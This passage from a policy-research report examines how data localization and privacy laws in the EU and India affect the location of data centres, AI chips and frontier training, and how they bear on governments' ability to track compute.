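The best evidence on how a privacy law affects the demand for computing seems at first to contradict all this. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used the records of a large cloud company to compare EU firms with American firms in the same industries that had used similar amounts of cloud computing. The GDPR took effect in May 2018. By the second year after that, the EU firms were storing 26% less data than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and using 15% less computing. (These are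 differences in logarithms; as ordinary percentages they are nearer 23% and 14%.)

The researchers attribute this to the cost of holding data. Under the GDPR, a firm has to secure personal data, record how it uses the data and answer requests to delete it, and it risks a fine if something goes wrong. Demirer and colleagues estimate that for the average firm these requirements were equivalent to a 22% rise in the price of data. Firms use data and computing together and cannot easily substitute one for the other, so they cut back on both. The largest cuts were in manufacturing, where computing fell by about 32%.

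These falls are relative to American firms, and cloud use was growing quickly in those years. European firms may well have used more computing in 2020 than in 2018, though less than they would have without the GDPR. A country can still need new data centres when a law slows the growth in demand.

The choice of firms matters more. For a clean comparison, Demirer and colleagues kept only firms that used data centres solely in the EU or solely in the United States before the GDPR. This excludes a multinational that ran part of its European business from Virginia and then moved it to Frankfurt. The study therefore measures how much firms already in Europe reduced their computing, but it cannot measure work arriving from abroad, which is the effect that would bring in new data centres.

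If European customers' total computing fell by 15%, the share done in Europe would have to rise by only about 18%, for example from 40% to just over 47%, to keep the amount done there the same. A larger rise would increase that amount. Both studies can therefore be right about the GDPR, although neither measured this share.

But the quota model doesn't explain the fall that Demirer and colleagues found. In the model, firms use less computing because the law forces them to buy more of it at the higher local price. The European firms in the cloud records already bought all of it locally, so a quota would not have affected them. They cut back because holding data had become more expensive. Kässi and Lehdonvirta say they could add such a cost to their model but leave it out for simplicity. Including it would make a stricter law reduce total compute by more and be somewhat less likely to increase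 local compute.

They also cite *Production, Trade, and Cross-Border Data Flows*, by Chang, Cong and colleagues, as evidence that privacy rules reduce demand for computing. That paper contributes a theoretical model of trade between countries that exchange data. The model gives reasons to expect such an effect, but the measurement comes from the cloud records.

### Sites, megawatts and operators

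The January draft counts sites, which range from small server halls to campuses that use as much power as a town. The April version also measures their size, using the capacity of each site's backup power supply in megawatts. For all countries, the estimated increase after a strict law is 21.5 megawatts a year, with a standard error of 32.3, so it could easily be zero. For consumer-facing economies, it is 78.7 megawatts a year, with a standard error of 6.3.

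That second figure is hard to accept as it stands. Before their laws, these countries added about 17 megawatts a year. The estimated increase is more than four times that amount, yet the number of new sites rose by only a third. Together, the two estimates imply that each extra site had a capacity of roughly 59 megawatts, compared with about 4 for earlier sites. This calculation is rough because the two databases cover different sites and the capacity database lists each site's latest known size instead of its size on opening. The result still makes it less likely that the new sites are all tiny.

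Neither version counts AI chips, and a data centre of a given capacity can hold either ordinary servers or the processors that frontier developers need. Kässi and Lehdonvirta accept that a quota could bring new sites and sensitive work into a country without making it much less dependent on foreign frontier compute.

The S&P data also miss many facilities that belong to governments, small local operators or companies that run servers on their own premises. Coverage is best where companies have to disclose a lot to investors. If the laws affect the missing sites as they do the others, the study understates the effect. The omission is more serious for tracking compute, because foreign governments would find it especially hard to follow a state-owned data centre in a country with weak disclosure rules.

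The study also cannot show who built the new sites. *Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis at Aalto University that Lehdonvirta supervised, hints that the largest cloud companies may not have. It applied the same kind of test to new availability zones, the groups of data centres through which these companies sell their services, and found no evidence that stricter transfer laws led to more of them, either overall or among the largest economies. The thesis argues that energy supply and economies of scale matter more to these companies, and that they can often comply by changing contracts and procedures instead of moving equipment.

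New zones are rare, so a modest effect could go undetected, and companies can expand existing zones without announcing new ones. But if the large cloud companies did not respond to the laws, the extra sites in the S&P data probably belong mostly to smaller operators. That would support the pessimists' worry about training runs split among many operators.

### Records that would settle the question

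Some of the necessary data is already public. Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository*, released their classification of transfer laws in more than 250 jurisdictions and a yearly count of availability zones for nine cloud companies from 2006 to 2025. Other researchers can use these to check how the laws were scored. This is worth doing because up to 14% of the laws Kässi and Lehdonvirta rechecked crossed the threshold for a strict law when they reworded the language model's instructions.

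The most direct evidence may be in the cloud company records that Demirer and colleagues used, which show how much computing each customer does in the EU and in the United States. The researchers excluded multinationals because the GDPR covers only part of their data, but these firms are the most able to move work between the two regions. Comparing their use in each region before and after 2018 would show whether they did. Researchers would also need records from a few European providers to identify customers who switched to a local company.

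To measure the effect on AI compute, researchers would also need each site's operator, opening date, capacity at opening and number of AI chips, as well as the dates of sector rules. Property records seldom include chip counts, so operators and chip makers would have to supply them. If a strict law brought more buildings but no more AI chips, that would support the view that localization mainly moves storage. If it also brought more chips, researchers would still need to find out whether anyone used them to train frontier models.

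## Does frontier training move with them?

A strict data law could bring frontier training to a country because data must stay there, or because companies build clusters there to serve local users. The data seldom matters for the largest training runs. The clusters deserve more attention, since a cluster that can serve one country's users may be about as large as one that can train a model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

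### Data that a developer can leave out

Developers seldom publish the contents of their pre-training corpora, but the records that localization laws keep within a country could probably make up only a small part of a corpus. If a hospital group held records on a million patients, at 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, the records would total 10 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 20-trillion-token corpus. A hundred such groups would supply 5%.

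A developer can also do without these records. Leaving out Indian payment histories does little harm to a general-purpose model, and few developers would move a three-month training run to Mumbai to include them. Localization laws affect fine-tuning and serving more because the data they cover can't be left out. A bank building a fraud detector needs its own records, and a chatbot has to process its users' questions.

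### How providers keep processing in a region

To serve a model from a new region, a provider copies the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers there. The model can be trained anywhere. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia all sell some form of local deployment, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

Providers differ in how precisely they let customers choose where their requests are processed. *Beyond Training* compared the companies' documentation as of May 2026. Anthropic's own service had two settings, "us" and "global", so a German bank that needed processing in Germany would have had to use Claude through a cloud platform. OpenAI let eligible customers set a region for new projects, and charged extra for this on models released from March 2026. Google's Vertex AI had the most detailed controls, including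 separate quotas for each region. Amazon's Bedrock had a feature that spread requests over several regions, which a customer under a strict law would have to configure carefully.

OpenAI's surcharge suggests that regional processing costs more, as the quota model in the previous section assumes. It doesn't show how much more, since a company can charge what customers will pay.

These services provide limited evidence for tracking chips because their logs record the region that admitted and routed a request, not the machine that ran the model. The logs are also most useful when the provider is honest. *Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

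### Compute North and Compute South

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the 17 countries and territories that had A100 or H100 chips in their October 2023 census the "Compute North", and the 13 that had only the older V100 the "Compute South". They call the rest of the world, including some rich countries, a "Compute Desert" because it had no AI chips in the six providers' public cloud regions.

A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres, usually named after a nearby city. The researchers checked the providers' websites and customer interfaces to see which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. Two of the five were versions that Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules, and no region offered either of them.

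| Place | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| EU | 29 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| India | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and UAE | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*The EU row adds up the member states. The paper's own EU totals are slightly higher and do not match its country figures.*

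China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, but most of China's had older chips. The four Gulf states had eight regions, and only one, in Saudi Arabia, had AI chips (V100s). The table probably understates the American lead because the census counted regions, not chips. The experts the researchers interviewed generally expected American regions to have more chips of any given type.

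One interviewee said that few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so providers prefer "a few super units" to spreading training capacity everywhere. The first large group of these customers was in the United States. Because training works well at a distance, growing demand in other countries didn't necessarily lead to new clusters there.

Data rules may have made some difference. Japan, the United Kingdom and France each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, though France had only one of each. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that legal or political obstacles might stop developers in these countries from training in the United States. But all three countries also have substantial AI industries, which could explain the pattern even if data rules had no effect.

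ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a follow-up census found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, up from 17 in 2023. Some of the increase may come from wider coverage, because the follow-up, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), included nine cloud providers instead of six.

### Where the chips are in 2026

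Newer figures measure computing power instead of counting regions. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. According to the report, China had about 18% of the chips by number, but they were slower on average.

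Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. Customs records are a poor guide to smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. Counting any smuggled chips that the records miss would raise China's share.

These shares show where chips are, not who uses them, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same caution about its own figures. Poleg's dashboard attributes nearly all training compute to the United States and China, based on the country associated with each model. If a Chinese model were trained in Malaysia, its compute would count as Chinese in the dashboard and as Malaysian in a census of sites.

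The five largest sites are all in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at each one draws between 636 and 1,246 megawatts, and notes that many new sites are close to major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the Midwest and South. Few places can supply a gigawatt to one customer, and a data law won't bring a site of that size to a country that can't.

Such sites are also very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A country that wants a frontier cluster therefore usually has to attract one of a few American companies or find tens of billions of dollars itself.

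Export licences affect China most clearly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, needs about 0.84 kilowatts. Without access to the best chips, a Chinese developer needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computation.

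The US government has also considered using licences to keep training at home. A January 2025 rule would have required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The companies could have put no more than 7% in any one country in a middle tier, and no more than 25% across that tier, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. A strict localization law in one of those countries could have required more local capacity than the American cap allowed. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes how export policy was changing again in late 2026.

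All this evidence about the effect of data laws is circumstantial. It shows that electricity, money and licences matter a lot, but it doesn't show that data laws matter little. Researchers might get a better test by using Epoch AI's customs estimates to check whether a country's chip imports rose after it tightened its law, as Kässi and Lehdonvirta did with buildings.

### How many chips a training run needs

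The formula from the first section, rearranged, gives the size of cluster that a run requires:

number of chips = total FLOP / (seconds × peak operations per chip per second × share of the peak achieved)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days (7.8 million seconds) needs about 32,000 chips, if each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and is used at 40% of that peak. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, they draw 45 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time needs 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

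These numbers are modest by current standards. The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 0.2% of them for three months. An H100's peak speed is close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, so sites are easy to compare. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and assumes that a developer could use the whole site at 40% of its peak.

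| Site | Country | Date of estimate | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 2 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 3 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | April 2026 | 280,000 | 10 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | January 2026 | 130,000 | 22 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | May 2026 | 84,000 | 34 |
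| Huawei Horinger | China | November 2026 | 81,000 | 36 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | April 2026 | 32,000 | 90 |

The Portuguese site, where Microsoft uses chips owned by the cloud company Nscale, almost exactly matches the cluster in the calculation. Malaysia shows the risk of relying on the 2023 census, which placed it in the Compute South with a single V100 region. By early 2026, it had a site that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days. Epoch AI's database doesn't record why companies chose these places, so it can't show whether data laws influenced their choices.

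The same arithmetic applies to the work that localization laws do affect. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on the hospital group's 10 billion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²¹ operations, which about 170 chips could do in a day. A law that requires this work to stay in the country gives nobody a reason to build a frontier cluster there.

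Serving that model takes more compute. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter, so if ten million people each exchanged 5,000 tokens a day with it, serving them would require 10²² operations daily. Serving tends to use chips less fully than training does. At 10% of peak performance, the service would occupy about 1,200 chips around the clock. If people gave long tasks to AI agents and used ten times as many tokens, it would occupy about 12,000.

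The lower figure is within a factor of three of the size of the cluster needed for a 10²⁵ run, and the higher one is well above it. These inputs are guesses, but a medium-sized country's serving capacity would be irrelevant to training only if they were far too high. To train on the chips, the operator would still need to link them with a fast network and take them away from paying users for weeks.

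Whether frontier training stays in a few countries therefore depends partly on what counts as frontier. Colossus 2 could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and no site on the list outside the United States comes close, but runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations are possible in far more places. A site's capacity shows only the largest run developers could attempt there, because they also use these sites for experiments and serving and need not devote a whole site to one run.

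### Training spread over several sites

All these calculations assume a single cluster in one place, but developers can also divide a run between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes.

The main difficulty is the amount of data the sites must exchange. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a terabit-per-second connection needs 16 seconds to send. If the sites combined their changes after every 20-second training step, they might spend nearly half their time waiting. Combining them every 50 steps would add less than 2% to the training time, though the model may learn somewhat less well because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Distance matters much less, since a signal crosses a continent in a few hundredths of a second.

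Some companies seem to have made training across multiple data centres work. *xAI's Colossus 2*, an industry analysis, calls Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data centre contractor Introl, repeats a claim by a Chinese research network, which links 40 cities, that it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim doesn't establish that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

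Multi-site training is strong evidence against the idea that a frontier run needs one enormous building. It is weaker evidence against the idea that such runs stay in a few countries, because in both of these examples a company or network can link sites without relying on foreign operators. A developer short of power in Texas can add a campus in Ohio more easily than one in Riyadh.

Localization laws could give a developer that badly needs restricted data from five countries a reason to train in all five. Each site could train on data that never leaves its country and send out only the changes to the model. Regulators might object, since it is sometimes possible to reconstruct training data from such changes.

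### Reinforcement learning on serving clusters

After pre-training, developers improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, and it can use much of the compute.

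It also tolerates distance. A remote cluster needs a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, and the text and scores it sends back are tiny by comparison. A company with serving clusters in twenty countries could use them for this at night, when fewer people are asking questions. Chips are also improving quickly at this work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

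Part of a frontier model's training could happen in a country that has only serving capacity, and neither the data center nor its network would look unusual. This is a stronger objection than multi-site pre-training because it applies to the clusters that localization laws encourage. The central cluster would still hold the main copy of the weights and make the updates, so the government there could learn about the whole run, while a country hosting a serving cluster would see only part of it.

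### Smaller clusters for the same result

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. That doesn't mean it took 90 times less compute to train, and a small model may look more capable on a few benchmarks than it is overall. But if the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that required 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years.

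In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, Rhodium Group argued that leading developers would use such savings to build better models rather than smaller clusters. Growth since then fits that prediction. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Efficiency gains therefore do little to spread the most advanced training, but they steadily allow more countries to train models that match last year's frontier.

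A developer can also train less and let the model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. About 320 chips could complete the smaller run in 90 days. The developer would instead use the saved compute to serve the model, and data localization laws have the most influence over which country serving happens in.

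## The European Union: transfer rules, sovereign clouds and public AI factories

The GDPR sets conditions for sending personal data outside Europe, but it does not require anyone to store the data in Europe. Court rulings have also repeatedly disrupted transfers to the United States. Companies therefore have a reason to process European data in Europe, though not necessarily with a European provider.

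### Transfers to the United States

A company has two main ways to send personal data abroad, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. The easier one is to rely on an adequacy decision, by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves a destination. Otherwise, the company can use standard contractual clauses, which commit the recipient to protecting the data but do not bind intelligence agencies.

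The United States has had three special arrangements. The Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield, because American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data. Under the third, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, an American company can import personal data without any other legal mechanism once it certifies that it follows the framework's rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

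The EU-US Data Privacy Framework remains in force. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and the court refused in September 2025. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the judges relied on an American executive order that limits surveillance and on the several bodies that oversee it. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Still Business as Usual*, but the Commission was still treating the framework as valid in June 2026.

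The framework may not last. Lawfare suggests that it may have survived more because Latombe's arguments were weak than because the framework is strong. Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU* reports that the General Court noted that the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law changes.

After the Privacy Shield ruling in 2020, companies that used standard clauses had to judge for themselves whether American surveillance law undermined those clauses. Companies that judged wrongly risked large fines, such as the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 over transfers that relied on them. Keeping the data in a European cloud region avoids much of this risk. In May 2021, ten months after the ruling, Microsoft promised to let European business and government customers store and process their data in the EU. The timing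 suggests that the ruling influenced this promise, although some customers wanted local processing for other reasons.

Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals said that companies would feel another disruption to EU-US data transfers more acutely today, especially in AI training (Euronews' *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US* (2025)). The disruption would probably affect serving before training, since a chatbot that answers Europeans from servers in Virginia constantly transfers personal data.

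Non-European companies provide most cloud hosting in Europe. EU companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three non-EU companies hold over 70%. The GDPR took effect and the Privacy Shield was struck down during those five years. EU companies' share might have fallen further without these changes, and small European operators may have opened many of the extra sites that Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted. But the market figures are evidence against the pessimists' fear that transfer rules scatter most compute among local companies. In Europe, the large American companies grew faster, and both the host government and the US government have some jurisdiction over their data centres.

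### Rules that require European hosting

Some governments want more from cloud services than a location in Europe. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, maintains a set of requirements for cloud services called SecNumCloud. The current version dates from March 2022, according to Gaia-X, a European cloud association. Under it, no single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of the provider, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%.

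American technology can still be part of such a service. Thales offers one built on Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini offer one built on Microsoft's. Both operators are French, so the US government has a weaker claim on them, although it may still have some influence over the software suppliers.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission published on 3 June 2026, would introduce sovereignty requirements for public bodies across the EU. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the Act's four "Union assurance levels". From level 1 upwards, the provider must be established in the EU and have its infrastructure there. Customer data, including metadata and telemetry (automatic records of how a system is running), must also stay in the EU unless the public customer explicitly asks otherwise.

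| Level | Provider under foreign control | Staff | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Outside technical support allowed, with safeguards | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed, if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | In the EU | Independent auditor |
| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved the country | EU citizens | Independent auditor |
| 4 | No foreign interference, and full control of the supply chain | EU citizens | Independent auditor |

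*The level 4 entry on foreign control follows the summary in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.*

Public bodies would generally have to use at least level 1. Activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as energy, health, policing and defence, would need level 2 or higher. Each government would choose the level after a risk assessment, and would have up to 12 months to move a service that fell short. A public body could buy an unrecognized service if no suitable recognized one existed or if the cost would be disproportionate.

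This is much closer to a data localization law than the GDPR is. It specifies where the machines must be and covers all customer data, personal or not. But it is milder than the bans common outside the OECD, because the customer can waive the location rule for data.

American companies would probably not get past level 2 with services they run themselves. To win approval for level 3, a country must have no laws that could force a provider to disrupt its service or to apply sanctions that European law doesn't recognize. American sanctions law makes this condition hard to meet, even apart from the CLOUD Act.

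Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the law to preserve the status quo. They criticize the "public order" test, which decides whether an activity needs more than level 1. If governments put most of their work at level 1, an American company with a European subsidiary and European data centres could keep most of its public-sector customers.

The effect on compute would be larger if the rules applied to private companies. At first, private firms in critical sectors could choose whether to assess their own risks. The Commission could later make these assessments compulsory through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, according to Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). Banks and energy companies buy far more computing than ministries do, so a decision to make assessments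 compulsory may affect compute more than the Act's first version.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), but Parliament and the national governments in the Council must agree on a final text. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a research briefing updated a week later, lists the proposal as legislation in progress and reports that some critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

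### What sovereignty rules would do to foreign oversight

Few public bodies will train a frontier model on an ordinary government cloud contract. The Act could still affect tracking, because a provider may find it simpler to apply one set of controls to a whole European region than to separate its public customers from the rest.

An American KYC rule, for example, would call for records such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records probably count as metadata or telemetry, so the telemetry requirement would make a covered service keep them in the EU, even without the EU's other rules against foreign demands for data.

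Level 2 also requires providers to block any remote feature of foreign software that could materially disrupt a system. This matters for chip location checks because the code that answers a timing server is software, even when it is built into the chip. A chip that only reports its position might comply, if the provider were allowed to send the reply abroad, but one that the manufacturer could disable for being in the wrong place almost certainly would not. A government that wants location checks in Europe would be wise to keep them separate from any power to disable chips.

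The criteria do not cover hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips, which would still be subject to American export law. The sovereignty rules therefore weaken the US government's leverage over the operator much more than its leverage over the chips.

The Act would also let European authorities demand information from a cloud provider, inspect its premises and question its staff, which should please the optimists. Authorities would normally have to answer each other's requests within two months. But they could use these powers only to enforce the sovereignty rules, so an agency that wanted to know about training runs would need a separate mandate. Only the country where the provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules. For the largest American companies, that may be Ireland or Luxembourg, even when the chips are in Portugal.

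### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU also pays for compute directly. Its "AI factories" are publicly supported computing centres where European researchers and companies can develop AI. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, counts 19 AI data centres in the existing network, from Finland to Spain.

On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids from companies to build seven much larger centres, called gigafactories. It is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the centres running now.

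If those chips were only as fast as an H100, one gigafactory would draw about 140 megawatts and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. All seven would have 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 in Memphis already had in November 2026. Newer chips are at least twice as fast, so the real total should be higher, but the largest American sites will also have grown by the time the gigafactories open. The gigafactories could train models like today's best, but probably not the best of 2028.

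McNeil reports that the seven sites would more than double the EU's current computing power. This comparison can only refer to the public network, which excludes private sites such as Mistral's data centre in Paris and the one Microsoft uses in Portugal.

Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion total had been committed when bidding opened, and the chips will still be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026). *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Andrei Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants the sites to be operational by mid-2028.

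### Data law or industrial policy?

The Commission justifies the gigafactories by Europe's shortage of computing power and its dependence on foreign suppliers. No data law required them. Their size will depend on subsidies, chips and electricity. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. The proposed Act is meant to remove other obstacles by having governments designate zones for data centres and decide on permits there within 12 months. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

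It is harder to explain why the American companies have cloud regions in Europe. Transfer rules give them a reason to build there, but so do low latency and a large market. The GDPR took effect throughout the EU on the same day, so a comparison between member states can't isolate its effect. The GDPR also can't explain why a cluster is in Portugal instead of Germany, since a German company can comply equally well using a cluster in either country.

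Public chip counts would help, but they are rare. Richardson and colleagues found US operators throughout much of Europe, but most of the data centre projects they studied worldwide had not published an exact chip count. The 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues found AI chips in fewer than a third of the EU's cloud regions, more than five years after the GDPR took effect. This is reasonably good evidence that transfer rules alone don't attract training clusters, and it supports the view that localization matters little for frontier training. It is weaker evidence about where models are served in 2026, because demand for AI has grown so much since the census.

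The effects of the two kinds of policy will be harder to separate in future, because the Act would have public bodies buy services hosted in Europe while speeding up the construction of data centres to host them. If European capacity doubles by 2031, both measures could have contributed.

The Act would also fund research on training across organizations. One of its "grand challenges" is to build industrial models by sending the training algorithm to each company's data, so that companies need not pool commercial secrets. Data transfer rules are not the reason, since personal data can already move freely within the EU. If this worked at scale, industrial policy would spread training runs over several operators, as pessimists expect localization to do. Cloud companies find such runs the hardest to detect.

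### What the EU knows about its own compute

Since 2024, most EU data centres above 500 kilowatts have had to send data to a European database every year. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Operators report who owns and runs the site, its location, floor area, installed computing power, server capacity, data traffic, and energy and water use. They do not have to report the number or type of AI chips they have.

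The threshold is low enough for tracking AI. Fewer than 400 H100s would reach it, while a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200. Almost any commercial site in the EU that could train a model covered by the AI Act's stricter duties should therefore be in the database already.

Officials could start looking for AI clusters among the thousands of ordinary data centres by using the existing figures. AI servers pack far more power into a given space, so officials could divide each site's installed computing power by the floor area of its computer rooms and look for high values. They would also find some scientific supercomputers this way. They would learn little about training, because energy use is reported as an annual total, not month by month, and operators don't report their customers.

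Researchers outside government can do even less, because the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. Those totals don't show which operators failed to report, so outsiders can't check whether a particular site has complied.

The proposed Act would have the Commission monitor how much compute is available in the EU, how much data centre capacity companies want, and where there are shortages. But its monitoring article does not mention AI chips and gives operators no new duty to report them. The Commission also plans only 25 full-time posts for all its work under the Act, 15 of them filled by existing staff.

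The EU could easily improve on this by adding a question about the number and type of AI chips to the energy form, which would give it a register of large clusters. The legal authority, the threshold and the reporting system are already in place, which is the best European evidence for the optimists. But the lack of such a question is also a reason for them to be cautious, because it shows that a government can host a great deal of compute without asking what chips it consists of.

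The EU should find it easier to track the compute it pays for. Under the Act, public computing centres would reserve time for "frontier AI priority projects" that the Commission has selected and that involve at least three member states. The Commission would so know who was training a model and roughly how much computing time they had. It could also make chip counts and customer records a condition of gigafactory funding. To track a private company training on its own chips, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the AI Act's duties for developers of large models.

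## India: strict rules for some sectors and subsidies for data centres

India's general privacy law puts fewer limits on data transfers abroad than the GDPR does, and its main duties begin only in May 2027. Older rules for payments, securities, insurance and telecoms are much stricter. Subsidies and tax breaks, mostly unrelated to data localization rules, are helping India's AI compute grow quickly.

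### A loose general law with a strict power in reserve

Parliament enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act on 11 August 2023, and the government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Under the Act, a company may send personal data to any country the government has not specifically restricted. It doesn't need the approved destination or standard contract that it would need under the GDPR.

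The rules are stricter for significant data fiduciaries, which are large data holders that the government designates based on how much personal data they hold and how sensitive it is. These companies must store in India the categories of data that the government will specify, according to CNBC-TV18's *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025). The rule also bars them from sending abroad the "traffic data" about how the specified data moves, which could include some of the logs an investigator would need to work out where a model had been serving Indian users.

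Another rule lets the government set conditions that must be met before anyone gives Indians' personal data to a foreign state. If an Indian cloud company were asked for the names of a customer's directors under an American KYC scheme, the rule could work as a blocking provision.

Neither restriction applies yet. The rules that set up a Data Protection Board took effect immediately (Bar and Bench, *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*). The transfer rules and the duties of large data holders start on 13 May 2027 (Hogan Lovells, *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*). Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* still gave that date in September 2026. A 2026 government order dealt with consent and data audits (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*). Companies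 may be building data centres before the 2027 date, but no general localization duty has forced them to.

Earlier drafts were stricter. In 2018, a committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna proposed that companies keep a copy of all personal data in India and process "critical" personal data only there. The government's 2019 bill narrowed the copying rule to sensitive data, such as health and financial records, and kept the rule on critical data. Technology companies objected, and the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. A new draft that November would have allowed transfers only to approved countries. The 2023 Act instead allows transfers unless the government objects.

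The power over large data holders brings back part of the 2019 bill in a less predictable form. Parliament would have debated the categories in the bill, whereas the government can now specify them by order after hearing from a committee it appoints.

### Payments, securities and other sectors

The Act leaves stricter sector rules in force. The best known comes from the central bank, which in April 2018 gave payment companies six months to store all their payment data only in India. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) justifies the rule by the need for "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including data held by the companies' suppliers. The bank enforced the order in 2021 by stopping American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers until they complied.

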